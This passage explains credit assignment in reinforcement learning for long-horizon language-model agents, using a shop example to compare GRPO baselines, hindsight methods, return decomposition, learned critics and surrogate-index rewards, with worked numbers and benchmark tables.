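Each rollout ends up with a single number, whether the developer waits a year for the shop's profit or simulates the year. A low number means the month of buying went badly, but the developer can't tell from it that the kettle order was the reason. This problem is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer.

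### One result for a thousand actions

Suppose a rollout contains 1,000 actions, and each independently adds $10 to the year's profit or takes $10 away, with equal chance. The total has a standard deviation of about $316. In a rollout that finishes one standard deviation above average, about 516 of the actions were good and 484 were bad. GRPO gives all of them the same advantage, so the update reinforces the bad actions as strongly as the good ones.

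The mistakes cancel out slowly, over many rollouts. To learn whether one choice gains or loses $10, the developer has to compare rollouts in which the other 999 actions also vary. The difference in average profit reaches twice its standard error only after about 4,000 rollouts.

GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, makes long rollouts noisier still because it stays the same however much the situation changes. *From Outcomes to Actions* derives the cost of using a baseline $\tilde{b}$ instead of the best one, $b^*$:

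$$\text{extra variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]\,(\tilde{b} - b^*)^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability. Suppose half of all rollouts succeed, earning a reward of 1, but only 10% succeed after a bad supply contract on day 5. For actions after that contract, the average squared gap between reward and baseline is 0.09 with a baseline of 0.1, the success rate at that point, 0.10 with no baseline, and 0.25 with GRPO's baseline of 0.5. GRPO's baseline is therefore worse than none for those actions. A learned critic can supply a separate baseline for each state, but developers have to train it first.

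### Treating the result as if it had been the goal

Hindsight relabelling makes use of rollouts that failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced it in 2017 as hindsight experience replay, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, summarize it as reusing the outcomes an agent achieved as alternative goals. In the shop, it could work like this:

1. The owner gives the agent a goal, such as selling 500 fans by the end of June. The agent orders 500 and sells 40.
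2. The developer changes the goal in the stored record to selling 40 fans.
3. The rollout now counts as a success, and training reinforces its actions for the new goal.

From many such records, the policy can learn which actions lead to which results, even if it has never reached the owner's goal. The method requires a policy that takes a goal as input, and it does not determine which goal is worth having.

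A related method uses the return as the goal. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training an agent on commands to achieve a given return within a given number of steps. The rollout with the cheap kettles would be a correct example of how to earn $38,000, and the owner could later ask the agent to earn $62,000.

Relabelling can also teach the policy that lucky actions were good. Suppose an order of 500 fans sells out only in a heatwave, which comes one year in ten. Across ten yearly records of that order, relabelling turns the heatwave year into a success at selling 500 fans and the other nine into successes at selling 40. If the developer trains only on the relabelled records, the order is never labelled a failure, and the policy's estimated chance of selling all 500 is 100% instead of 10%. Training on the nine failures under their original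 goal as well would reduce this error.

### Paying each step the change in the predicted return

Return decomposition divides the final result among the steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network on completed rollouts to predict the final return after every step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, $g_0 = 0$ and $R$ is the real return after $T$ steps, the rewards are

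$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad r_{\text{correction}} = R - g_T$$

The table applies this to four decisions from the rollout with the cheap kettles, using invented predictions.

| Decision | Predicted profit for the year | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3: renews the usual contracts | $60,000 | +$60,000 |
| Day 12: orders the cheap kettles | $45,000 | −$15,000 |
| Day 18: restocks towels | $45,000 | $0 |
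| Day 27: cancels a late delivery of garden chairs | $46,000 | +$1,000 |
| Correction once the real profit is known | $38,000 (real) | −$8,000 |

The new rewards add up to the real profit: 60,000 − 15,000 + 0 + 1,000 − 8,000 = 38,000. The sum is $R$ whatever the predictions are, because each prediction is added once and subtracted once. A baseline removes most of the first $60,000, which the shop would earn in any rollout. GRPO gave all four decisions the same advantage, −1.73, whereas with the new rewards most of the blame falls on the kettle order and none on the towels.

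Poor predictions slow learning, but they don't change the best policy, because every rollout keeps its original total. The table assumes the network was trained on enough completed rollouts to predict that this supplier's kettles will fail. Without that training, the prediction would stay near $60,000 on day 12, and the correction at the end would contain the whole loss.

A network can also learn to predict the loss from the wrong evidence. If records from later months show many returned kettles, the network can predict the loss from the returns and ignore the order that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. To prevent it, they gave the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that later inputs would not repeat information from earlier ones.

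Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent had to give up small immediate rewards to reach a bomb, in return for a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. RUDDER learned faster than every method they compared it with, and its lead widened as the delay grew. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER had higher final scores than a PPO baseline on 29 and lower ones on 23, a split that chance alone could easily produce. But it improved scores considerably on four games that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards. They warn that the prediction network has trouble with very long sequences, and in the Atari tests they limited it to pieces of 500 frames.

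Later researchers tried simpler ways to divide the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two of them. One method learns a reward for each action so that the rewards in a rollout add up to roughly its return. The other spreads the return evenly over the steps.

### Comparing an action's probability before and after the outcome

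*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) starts from a known outcome and estimates how relevant an earlier action was to it. The method compares $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the policy takes the action, with $h(a \mid s, \text{outcome})$, the probability that it took the action given the outcome.

Suppose 100 rollouts reach the same state on day 12, and a rollout succeeds if the year's profit is above $55,000.

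| Choice on day 12 | Rollouts | Successes | Share of all rollouts (π) | Share of successes (h) | h / π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap kettles | 20 | 4 | 20% | 6.7% | 0.33 |
| Usual kettles | 80 | 56 | 80% | 93.3% | 1.17 |

Multiplying the overall success rate, 60%, by the ratio for the cheap kettles gives the success rate after that order, 20%, so the order's advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A towel order that makes no difference is equally common in all rollouts and in successful ones, so its ratio is 1 and its advantage is zero.

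In this example the ratio adds nothing to a simple count of successes. It becomes useful when a model can estimate $h$ for situations that occur only once in the records. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) describes how to train such a model to predict which action the agent took, given the state at the time and a later state. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that the method is not a critic, because it keeps the observed rewards and only changes their weights.

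### Letting the language model score its own actions

A language agent's possible actions are all the texts it could write, which makes a separate hindsight model hard to train. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent itself instead. Its method, HCAPO, adds the final result to the agent's prompt and measures how probable the agent's action becomes. This takes one pass over text the agent has already written, with no new text generated, and took 8.3% of training time.

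The credit for action $t$ is the return multiplied by a weight $\rho_t$, limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2:

$$Q_t = \rho_t \, \gamma^{T-t} R$$

HCAPO compares these credits across the group and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. Its weight differs slightly from the ratio in the table above because it divides an action's hindsight score by the average hindsight score in the rollout, not by the action's original probability. A routine towel order that the agent would have placed anyway can therefore receive a high weight. RELACE corrects this by scoring each action twice, with and without the outcome in the prompt, and dividing one score by the other. If the towel order scores 0.9 both times, the ratio is 1.

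RELACE also compares each action only with others taken from nearly the same state, an idea from GiGPO (Feng et al., 2025). GiGPO makes the same comparison without hindsight, so it is a stricter baseline than GRPO.

In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate the hindsight ratio without using the model for scoring. If an action always leads to the same next state, the ratio equals the chance of success in the new state divided by the chance in the old one. They estimate these chances by merging identical states from several rollouts into a graph and working backwards from the successes. Each step's credit is the logarithm of its ratio. These credits add up along a rollout, so the method is a form of return decomposition that uses the log-probability of success in place of predicted profit.

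Researchers tested all three methods on Qwen2.5-7B with WebShop and ALFWorld. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cooling a potato and putting it on the dining table. The table gives success rates in percent, with the GRPO and GiGPO scores that each paper reports.

| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO | GiGPO | Method | WebShop: GRPO | GiGPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO (Tan and colleagues) | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
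| RELACE (Chakrabarti and Indurthi) | 83.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| GraphHCA (Zhu and colleagues) | 73.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |

Each method beats GRPO by at least 7 points, which is good evidence that crediting individual steps helps. The evidence that hindsight itself helps is much weaker, since the gains over GiGPO range from 0.4 to 3.9 points. Baseline scores also vary between papers, by 10 points for GRPO on ALFWorld, and both HCAPO and RELACE take baseline scores from earlier papers. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on WebShop, the RELACE paper reports a GRPO score of 71.4%, which is higher than HCAPO's 68.5%.

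Other settings may explain part of the gains. Tan and colleagues noticed that the model gave high scores to a final step such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the object. So they averaged each action's credit with that of the next action, and HCAPO then reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. RELACE uses a discount factor of 0.6 per step, compared with 0.95 for its GiGPO baseline. The lower value favours short routes much more strongly, which may account for some of RELACE's advantage.

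One comparison within RELACE isolates the hindsight ratio better. On WebShop with the smaller model, weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and dividing by the original score raised this to 79.4%. But the full method's runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the 3.6-point difference is only suggestive.

### Grouping actions by what they mean

*From Outcomes to Actions* addresses a different weakness, which is that an agent rarely writes exactly the same action twice. An order for "40 kettles from Baker" and one to "buy Baker kettles, quantity 40" count as unrelated actions, so results from one provide no evidence about the other. The paper's method, hindsight policy optimization (HPO), uses a small model to turn each action and its context into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. It then looks for the scoring function $v$ that best separates actions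 in successful rollouts from actions in general:

$$\max_{v}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v]\Big)$$

The function's slope can't exceed 1, so nearby points must have similar scores. This reduces noise but can hide small but important differences. For example, orders for good and bad kettles might differ only in the supplier's name. If the small model places them close together, HPO has to give them nearly the same score.

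On seven search-based question-answering datasets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.1% accuracy when trained with HPO, up from 39.5% with GRPO. On TextCraft, a crafting game, success rose from 87% to 93%. HPO's extra calculations took about 0.8% of training time.

A second version of HPO compares the agent's actions with a fixed collection of successful rollouts from the untrained model, and it did about as well as the first. One test with a smaller model removed the outcome reward from training and used only these comparisons, and the final model was only slightly worse. A shop developer could use this version during the one-year wait, with old successful rollouts as the collection. But the updates would depend on how closely new orders resemble old ones, not on how the new orders turned out.

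### Missing outcomes, luck and false causes

Credit assignment can't begin until the outcome is known, and it needs outcomes that vary. HCAPO and RELACE multiply the return by a weight, so when a failed rollout has a return of zero, every action gets zero credit regardless of the action's hindsight score. Like GRPO, the version of HPO that relies on new rollouts can't learn effectively when the whole group fails. The version that uses a fixed collection avoids this problem only because the collection already contains successes.

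An exact hindsight ratio would measure the average effect of an action. The policy chooses at random given what it has read, so rollouts from the same state with different choices form a small randomized experiment. The scores in HCAPO and RELACE instead measure how plausible the action looks to a language model that has seen the result. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as showing relevance, not causal contribution.

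An action can look plausible in hindsight just because the result shows it was taken. RELACE's scoring prompt for WebShop replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the exact page where the agent finished. If that page shows a medium shirt, clicking "medium" becomes more probable, whether or not medium was the right size. This does little harm when a wrong purchase earns zero, but a shop's yearly profit is rarely zero. If the year-end record mentions the cheap kettles, the order for them could get the maximum weight of 1.2. Without discounting, this would raise the order's credit from $38,000 to $45,600.

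The effect of luck is hardest to remove when an action is rare. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that with few rollouts, comparisons between states can give far too much credit to an unusual action that happened to be followed by good ones. HCAPO and RELACE can both make this worse because they delete any negative step-level credit in a successful rollout. This protects useful actions from noise, but it also lets a bad order in a lucky rollout keep its full share of the credit for the success.

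The tests also leave out most of what makes the shop difficult. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps and HCAPO's search tasks allow four turns, and the result arrives immediately. In the shop, the weather and competitors would affect profits for a year after the last order. Return decomposition could separate out some of these effects if the records covered that year. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer whose delivery costs depend partly on the weather. A network that has learned this pattern can attribute those costs to the weather instead of the choice of watch. It could attribute a poor August to rain in the same way, but only if the shop's records included rainfall.

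## How can a learned critic stand in for an outcome not yet seen?

Credit assignment has to wait for an outcome, but a critic can supply a training signal earlier by estimating the return still to come. Taylor and Taylor suggest this for rollouts that last weeks, so that training can proceed before they end. The drawback is that any bias in the critic's estimates carries over into the training signal.

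### Subtracting a prediction and relying on one

Suppose that on the morning of day 12 the critic predicts a year's profit of $70,000 for the household goods shop, which is too high. One rollout buys the cheap kettles and makes $38,000, while another buys the usual kettles and makes $60,000. If the developer waits for these results and subtracts the prediction as a baseline, the advantages are −$32,000 and −$10,000, which still differ by the real $22,000. As with any baseline, the critic's error doesn't change the average update, so the same policy is still best.

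Now suppose the developer stops both rollouts on day 30 and uses the critic's prediction in place of the rest of the year. This is called bootstrapping. The shop with the cheap kettles has more cash that day, so a critic that hasn't learned what happens to those kettles might predict $61,000 for this shop and $60,000 for the other. Training then favours the cheap kettles. An error in a bootstrapped value is harmless only if it is the same for every state the agent could have reached.

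To see how such an error enters the update, split the return at step $H$, where the rollout stops:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^{H-t} G_H$$

The developer has observed the rewards in the sum but not $G_H$, the return from step $H$ onward. The average of $G_H$ over everything that could follow state $s_H$ is, by definition, the value $V(s_H)$. Putting the critic's estimate $\hat{V}$ in its place gives the training target:

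$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-t-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H-t}\,\hat{V}(s_H)$$

If the estimate is exact, the target is correct on average. If the estimate is off by $10,000 on day 30 and γ is 0.998 per day, the target for the order on day 12 is off by about $9,650.

### When training treats a time limit as the end

The bootstrapped target is right only if the task continues after step $H$. A pop-up shop that closes for good on day 30 has no later profit, so its value at that point is zero, and the agent should sell off the stock by then. An ordinary shop is still open on day 31, so its value on day 30 should include what it can still earn.

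*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a training cut-off as a real ending. The paper demonstrates the difference on a small grid, with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and every attempt stops after three steps.

| How training handled the limit | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
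| As a real ending, with the remaining time hidden | To head for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| As a real ending, with the remaining time shown | To head for the nearest goal if there was time, and otherwise to stay put |
| As a cut-off, with the critic's value for the last state | To head for the goal worth 50 |

When the time left is hidden from the agent, the same square is sometimes followed by another move and sometimes by the end of the episode. Training averages the two cases, so it assigns value even to squares from which the goal is out of reach. Using complete returns instead of bootstrapping prevents this error, but the agent still can't plan around a time limit it can't see.

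The effect was larger on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent that knew its remaining time learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the limit, which gained distance but would have ended a longer run. When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the cut-off instead, an agent trained on 200-step attempts learned to hop for at least a million steps. A shop agent trained with the value set to zero on day 30 has a similar reason to empty the shelves on day 29.

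Current training code follows the same rule. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast routines for these calculations, uses a value of zero after a true ending and a separately supplied value after a cut-off. The next value stored in memory belongs to the next rollout, so using it would credit one rollout with another's expected future reward.

Developers of language models sometimes deliberately treat a cut-off as a failure. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ThinkPrune, a method that gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and tightens the limit in rounds. This makes sense when a developer wants shorter reasoning, but not when a shop's training month has simply run out.

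### A year in twelve segments

Suppose the agent runs the shop for a 360-day year, and the owner counts the year as a success if the shop makes more than $55,000. The developer divides the year into twelve 30-day segments. Each rollout covers one segment and starts from a state where an earlier segment ended. The only reward is 1 for a successful year and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1, so the value of a state is the chance of success from there.

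Only segment 12 ends with a real result. At the other eleven boundaries the developer relies on the critic, and the result passes backwards:

1. The developer fits the critic's value at boundary 11, where segment 12 begins, to the real year-end results.
2. Rollouts of segment 11 end at boundary 11. The developer uses the values just fitted there as targets for the critic at boundary 10.
3. The same step repeats until it reaches boundary 1, whose values score the orders in segment 1.

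Suppose shops succeed 20% of the time if they bought the cheap kettles in segment 1 and 70% otherwise, and the critic starts by predicting 60% for every shop. The table shows the critic's average prediction for shops that bought the cheap kettles.

| | Boundary 1 | Boundary 10 | Boundary 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fitting | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After one fit | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| After two fits | 60% | 20% | 20% |
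| After eleven fits | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The values at boundary 1 do not discourage the kettle order until the eleventh fit. But with shops at every stage of the year, all twelve segments can run during the same thirty days. The eleven fits then need only computing time, so the developer gets a year-end signal after a month.

This works only if some of those shops bought the cheap kettles months ago and their records show it. The kettles don't start to fail until segment 8. If the record at boundary 5 omits which kettles the shop has sold, the critic can't distinguish shops with good kettles from shops with bad ones at that point, and the loss can't pass back beyond that boundary.

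Errors also pass back from each boundary to the one before it. If each fit leaves the critic's value 0.02 above its target, the value at boundary 11 is 0.02 too high. The target at boundary 10 includes that error, and the fit there adds another 0.02, so the value is 0.04 too high. By boundary 1 the error is 11 × 0.02 = 0.22, and a shop with cheap kettles appears to have a 42% chance of success instead of 20%.

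The effect on training depends on which shops' estimates are biased. If every estimate rises by 0.22, the comparison between orders is unchanged. If only the estimates for shops with extra cash rise, the cheap kettles still score below the usual ones, at 42% against 70%. But a less harmful order that raised early cash and had a true chance of 55% would appear to have 77%, and training would push the agent toward it over the usual kettles. Independent errors in both directions would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.07 (0.02 × √11).

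Four ninety-day segments would have only three fitted boundaries and an error of 0.06, but each round of rollouts would take three times as long. The developer could also follow some shops for the whole year and fit the critic at boundary 1 directly to their results. That value would then have only its own error of 0.02.

### Why developers dropped the critic and then brought it back

A critic is usually a second network about the size of the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory that training needs for model weights. It also has to be accurate to be useful. GRPO avoids both problems by using the average reward across a group of attempts at the same problem as the baseline. When an attempt at a mathematics problem takes a minute, running eight more uses fewer resources than training a good critic.

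Group baselines are harder to use on long agent tasks. The whole group has to wait for its slowest rollout, and some tasks, such as running a real shop for a month, can't be repeated under the same conditions. A critic can supply a baseline for a single rollout, so no group is needed.

Hou and colleagues built their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), on this idea, and the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used it. Apart from skipping tool output when it computes advantages, SAO works as follows:

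- The policy makes one attempt at each task, and the attempt goes to the trainer as soon as it ends. A batch of 128 rollouts covers 128 tasks, where the GRPO comparison covered 16 tasks eight times each.
- The trainer updates the critic twice for every policy update, so that its values keep up with the changing policy.
- The critic's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stay frozen during reinforcement learning. The researchers had traced most of the critic's unstable gradients to these layers.
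- The critic trains on a large set of data before reinforcement learning starts. During it, the critic's targets are the full observed results of finished rollouts, so one prediction's error does not pass into another.
- A filter drops any token whose probability has changed too much since the rollout. In the mathematics runs, it dropped tokens that had become less than 0.7 times or more than 6 times as likely.

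Ross Taylor also stresses the critic's starting point. He says his former team at Meta got strong but unpublished results from Llama 2 by starting the critic from a model already trained to judge answers.

Hou and colleagues compared SAO with two versions of GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first four tests are math problems solved with a Python tool, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software repairs.

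| Test (accuracy, %) | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's filter | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | not reported | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics comes from the filter, which is separate from the critic. GRPO without the filter collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores are from before then. The remaining gap of about 3 to 4 points is consistent with the critic helping but doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because SAO also trained on eight times as many different tasks per batch.

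The researchers also tested the critic more directly. When they replaced it with the average of each task's last eight rewards, accuracy fell to 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME. Updating the critic only once per policy update lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on AIME and 5 on BeyondAIME. Unfreezing the attention layers lowered it by almost 7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. A critic that valued whole turns instead of tokens also did worse. So a good estimate for the particular state seems to matter a lot, and the details of training the critic somewhat less.

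The team also tested SAO on a writing task in which the rewarded style changed twice during training. SAO recovered faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the previous style. A shop's critic would face similar changes in customers' tastes. But rewards arrived immediately in this and all of SAO's other tests. The experiments are good evidence that a critic works as a baseline, but they provide little evidence that it can replace a result that is months away.

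The choice between groups and critics may not last. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, combines group comparisons with a critic.

### Can a critic tell a good action from a bad one?

*From Outcomes to Steps* tests how well critics rank alternative actions on ALFWorld and WebShop. The researchers took a partly finished task, sampled several next actions, and played each one to the end several times. They then checked how often an ordinary PPO critic ranked a pair of actions in the same order as the real results. The critic was less accurate further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the earliest decisions. It also improved unevenly during training.

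That is discouraging for long tasks, where early decisions are the ones that most need a critic. The paper's remedy, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, $p_t$, which predicts the chance that the task will eventually succeed. The trainer fits it to the final outcome of each rollout. An action's immediate credit is the change in that chance:

$$\delta_t^S = p_{t+1} - p_t$$

At the end of the rollout, the real outcome (1 or 0) replaces the last prediction. The trainer sums later changes in the prediction with shrinking weights, as in generalized advantage estimation, and adds the result to the usual advantage.

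SCALE reduces this extra credit when the predictions are poor. It compares their Brier score with the score from always predicting the batch's success rate, and separately measures how much of the variation in outcomes they explain. The extra credit's weight is proportional to the product of the two results. Suppose 60% of rollouts succeed. Always predicting 60% gives a Brier score of 0.24. If the critic scores 0.18 and its predictions average 60%, both measures equal 0.25 and their product is about 0.06, so a mediocre critic like this one has very little influence.

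The table compares SCALE with PPO and with the best other reinforcement-learning method in each test. The first three rows give success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, and the last two give Qwen3-8B's average score over four attempts.

| Test | PPO | Best other method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.4 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 24.0 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 68.7 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| BFCL-v4 (function calls) | 36.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
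| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 26.7 | 50.4 | 49.1 |

The gains over PPO are large, but the success prediction may not explain most of them. Without the second output, SCALE should be close to ordinary PPO, yet that version still scored 43.3 on BFCL-v4 and 39.9 on AppWorld, so something else in the set-up seems to have helped. In the ScienceWorld figures, an attempt that runs out of steps can count as a success if it has earned any points, so the critic there learns to predict something weaker than finishing the task.

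### Valuing actions the agent did not take

A critic normally scores only the path the agent followed. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, also use it to score alternatives. Their method, WM-PPO, adds a world model, which predicts what the environment will show after an action. Training works in four steps:

1. At each state the policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
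2. The world model predicts the next observation for each different proposal, and the critic values the state that would result.
3. The update shifts probability towards the proposal with the highest value. The average of the four values also becomes an extra target for the critic at the current state.
4. From each main attempt, the policy plays three real branches, each starting at a random step and, where possible, taking a different action there. Their results determine how much weight such comparisons receive in later updates.

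The last step matters because the critic's rankings are often poor. In a test on ALFWorld, the critic ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, even when it estimated the values of the real next states. It ranked 71% correctly in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between values. It also ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none.

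WM-PPO therefore sorts comparisons into three bins by the size of the gap. For each bin, it measures the average gain in real success, $g$, from following the critic's preference in $n$ recent branch comparisons. The bin's weight is

$$w = \frac{n}{n+40} \cdot \frac{g}{0.05}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, and it is zero if there are fewer than 20 comparisons. A bin with 60 comparisons and a gain of 0.03 gets a weight of 0.36. When the researchers fixed every weight at 1 in a single run on ScienceWorld, success rose fastest at first but later grew no faster than with PPO.

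Gao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each method.

| Method | ALFWorld success | Real steps | ScienceWorld success | Real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 105,000 | 39.3% | 113,000 |
| PPO with more rollouts | 83.1% | 150,000 | 43.8% | 156,000 |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 102,000 | 52.9% | 128,000 |

The step counts leave out the moves that WM-PPO replays to get back to a branching point. With those moves included, WM-PPO makes about as many calls to the environment as the larger PPO run, and it uses 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as the smaller PPO run. WM-PPO matched the strongest refinements of PPO on ALFWorld and beat them by 6.5 points on ScienceWorld, but that lead shrank to 2.2 points when the agents sampled their actions instead of always taking the most likely one.

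An attempt that reached 40 steps counted as a failure, with no bootstrapping. The agent had to finish within 40 steps and could see a step counter, so this was a real time limit in the sense of Pardo and colleagues. Every outcome in these tests was known as soon as the attempt ended. The branches also require resetting the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated shop but not in a real one.

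### Keeping the critic tied to real outcomes

WM-PPO's results also depended on updating the world model as the policy changed. One ScienceWorld experiment kept the initial world model fixed. Late in training, even the comparisons with the largest gaps agreed with real outcomes only 53–64% of the time, compared with 88–93% when the world model kept learning. By then the policy was reaching new situations that the old model predicted badly.

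The appendix to *From Outcomes to Steps* gives a bound for the same problem in a critic. Let $\hat{p}$ be the predicted chance of success and $p^*$ the true one. If no state is more than $C$ times as common after a particular action as it is in the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after action}}\,|\hat{p} - p^*| \;\le\; \sqrt{C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\big]}$$

Suppose the critic's typical error over all the shops' records is 0.02, which makes the average squared error 0.0004. If shops full of cheap kettles are 25 times as common after the kettle order as they are in the records, the average error for them could be as high as 0.10. If the records contain no such shops, no finite $C$ exists, so the bound guarantees nothing. A critic with a low average error can therefore still have a large error in the states that the policy reaches when its behavior changes.

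Developers can choose where to collect more real outcomes. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a method for doing this with a limited number of extra rollouts. The method selects states, plays additional continuations from them and uses the results to correct the critic's values.

Stopping rollouts early saves time but removes outcomes the critic could have learned from. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes ESPO, which abandons attempts at mathematics problems partway through, using a threshold based on the critic's estimate, and scores them as failures. ESPO cut the amount of generated text by more than 20% and reached 46.3% on AIME 2024, against 42.4% when the same share of attempts was stopped at random. But in mathematics, an early wrong step often makes the final answer wrong, and the survey finds no good evidence that the result carries over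 to agent tasks whose outcome is decided late. If ESPO abandons an attempt that would have recovered, it still scores the attempt as a failure, and no real outcome arrives to correct the score.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) has a safeguard against this. Its predictor also ends rollouts early when its confidence in the result is high, but in one setting a quarter of each group always runs to completion, so every group has some real rewards.

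The shop's developer could do the same by training on thirty-day segments while following a quarter of the shops to the end of the year. A critic can stand in for the year's result only if the developer has fitted it to actual results from states like those it now has to value. If the agent starts buying kettles from a supplier that none of the followed shops has used, the value the critic gives them is a guess until customers have owned some long enough for defects to show.

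## What happens when the reward is a forecast of the outcome?

A developer who uses a critic still needs some rollouts to continue until the real result. With a predicted-outcome reward, every rollout can end on day 30. For the household goods shop, the method would work like this:

1. The developer collects records of past shops. Each record includes what was visible after a month, such as sales, cash, stock and returned goods, and the shop's profit over the following year.
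2. The developer fits a predictor that estimates the year's profit from the early measures.
3. When a rollout ends, the predictor receives the same measures from the agent's shop.
4. The prediction becomes the rollout's reward, and training continues as with any other reward.

The predictor can be a statistical model, a language-model judge that reads the whole rollout, or a person. Carlsmith describes people rewarding the model based on whether its short-term behaviour seems to be leading to long-term profit. They can base this judgement on any results that arrive soon enough to wait for. A judge or a person may notice warning signs missing from the shop's figures, such as a supplier's evasive email, but a statistical model is easier to test against thousands of past cases.

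### When does a forecast rank actions correctly?

Economists face a similar problem when they evaluate a job-training programme whose effects on earnings take a decade to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper they first circulated in 2019, work out when early results can replace late ones. Let $Y$ be the long-run outcome, $S$ the early measures and $X$ what was known before the action, such as the shop's size. The surrogate index is the average outcome of past cases with the same early measures and background:

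$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

If chance decides who takes the action, its estimated long-run effect is the difference in the average index:

$$\hat\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{action}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{no action}]$$

This estimate is correct under three conditions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Among cases with the same background, those with and without the action do not differ in other ways that matter. Training largely meets this condition because the policy chooses its actions at random.
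- **Surrogacy.** Once the early measures are known, the action says nothing more about the outcome. The action must therefore affect the outcome only through those measures.
- **Comparability.** The early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the new cases as in the past ones, and the past cases cover the same range.

Surrogacy can fail even if the action affects the outcome only through the early measures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause may raise both the early measures and the outcome. For example, a busy street can raise both a shop's first-month sales and its profit over the year, so the surrogate index overstates how much an agent adds to the year's profit by raising first-month sales.

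When the conditions hold, a forecast arrives sooner than the real result and also leaves out luck that comes later. In the earlier example, luck gave yearly profit a standard deviation of $15,000, so the developer needed about 1,800 shops per supplier to detect a $1,000 difference. If luck in the first month gives the forecast a standard deviation of only $5,000, about 200 shops per supplier are enough.

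### A check against nine years of real results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside County in the late 1980s assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

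The researchers then estimated this effect without using Riverside's later results. They fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other California locations, ignoring who had received the programme there. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming the effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
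|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The effect measured over those six quarters was almost double the nine-year result, because the programme's benefits faded. But with only one quarter of data, the index missed most of the effect. Even if some early period would be enough, a shop developer can't assume that thirty days is.

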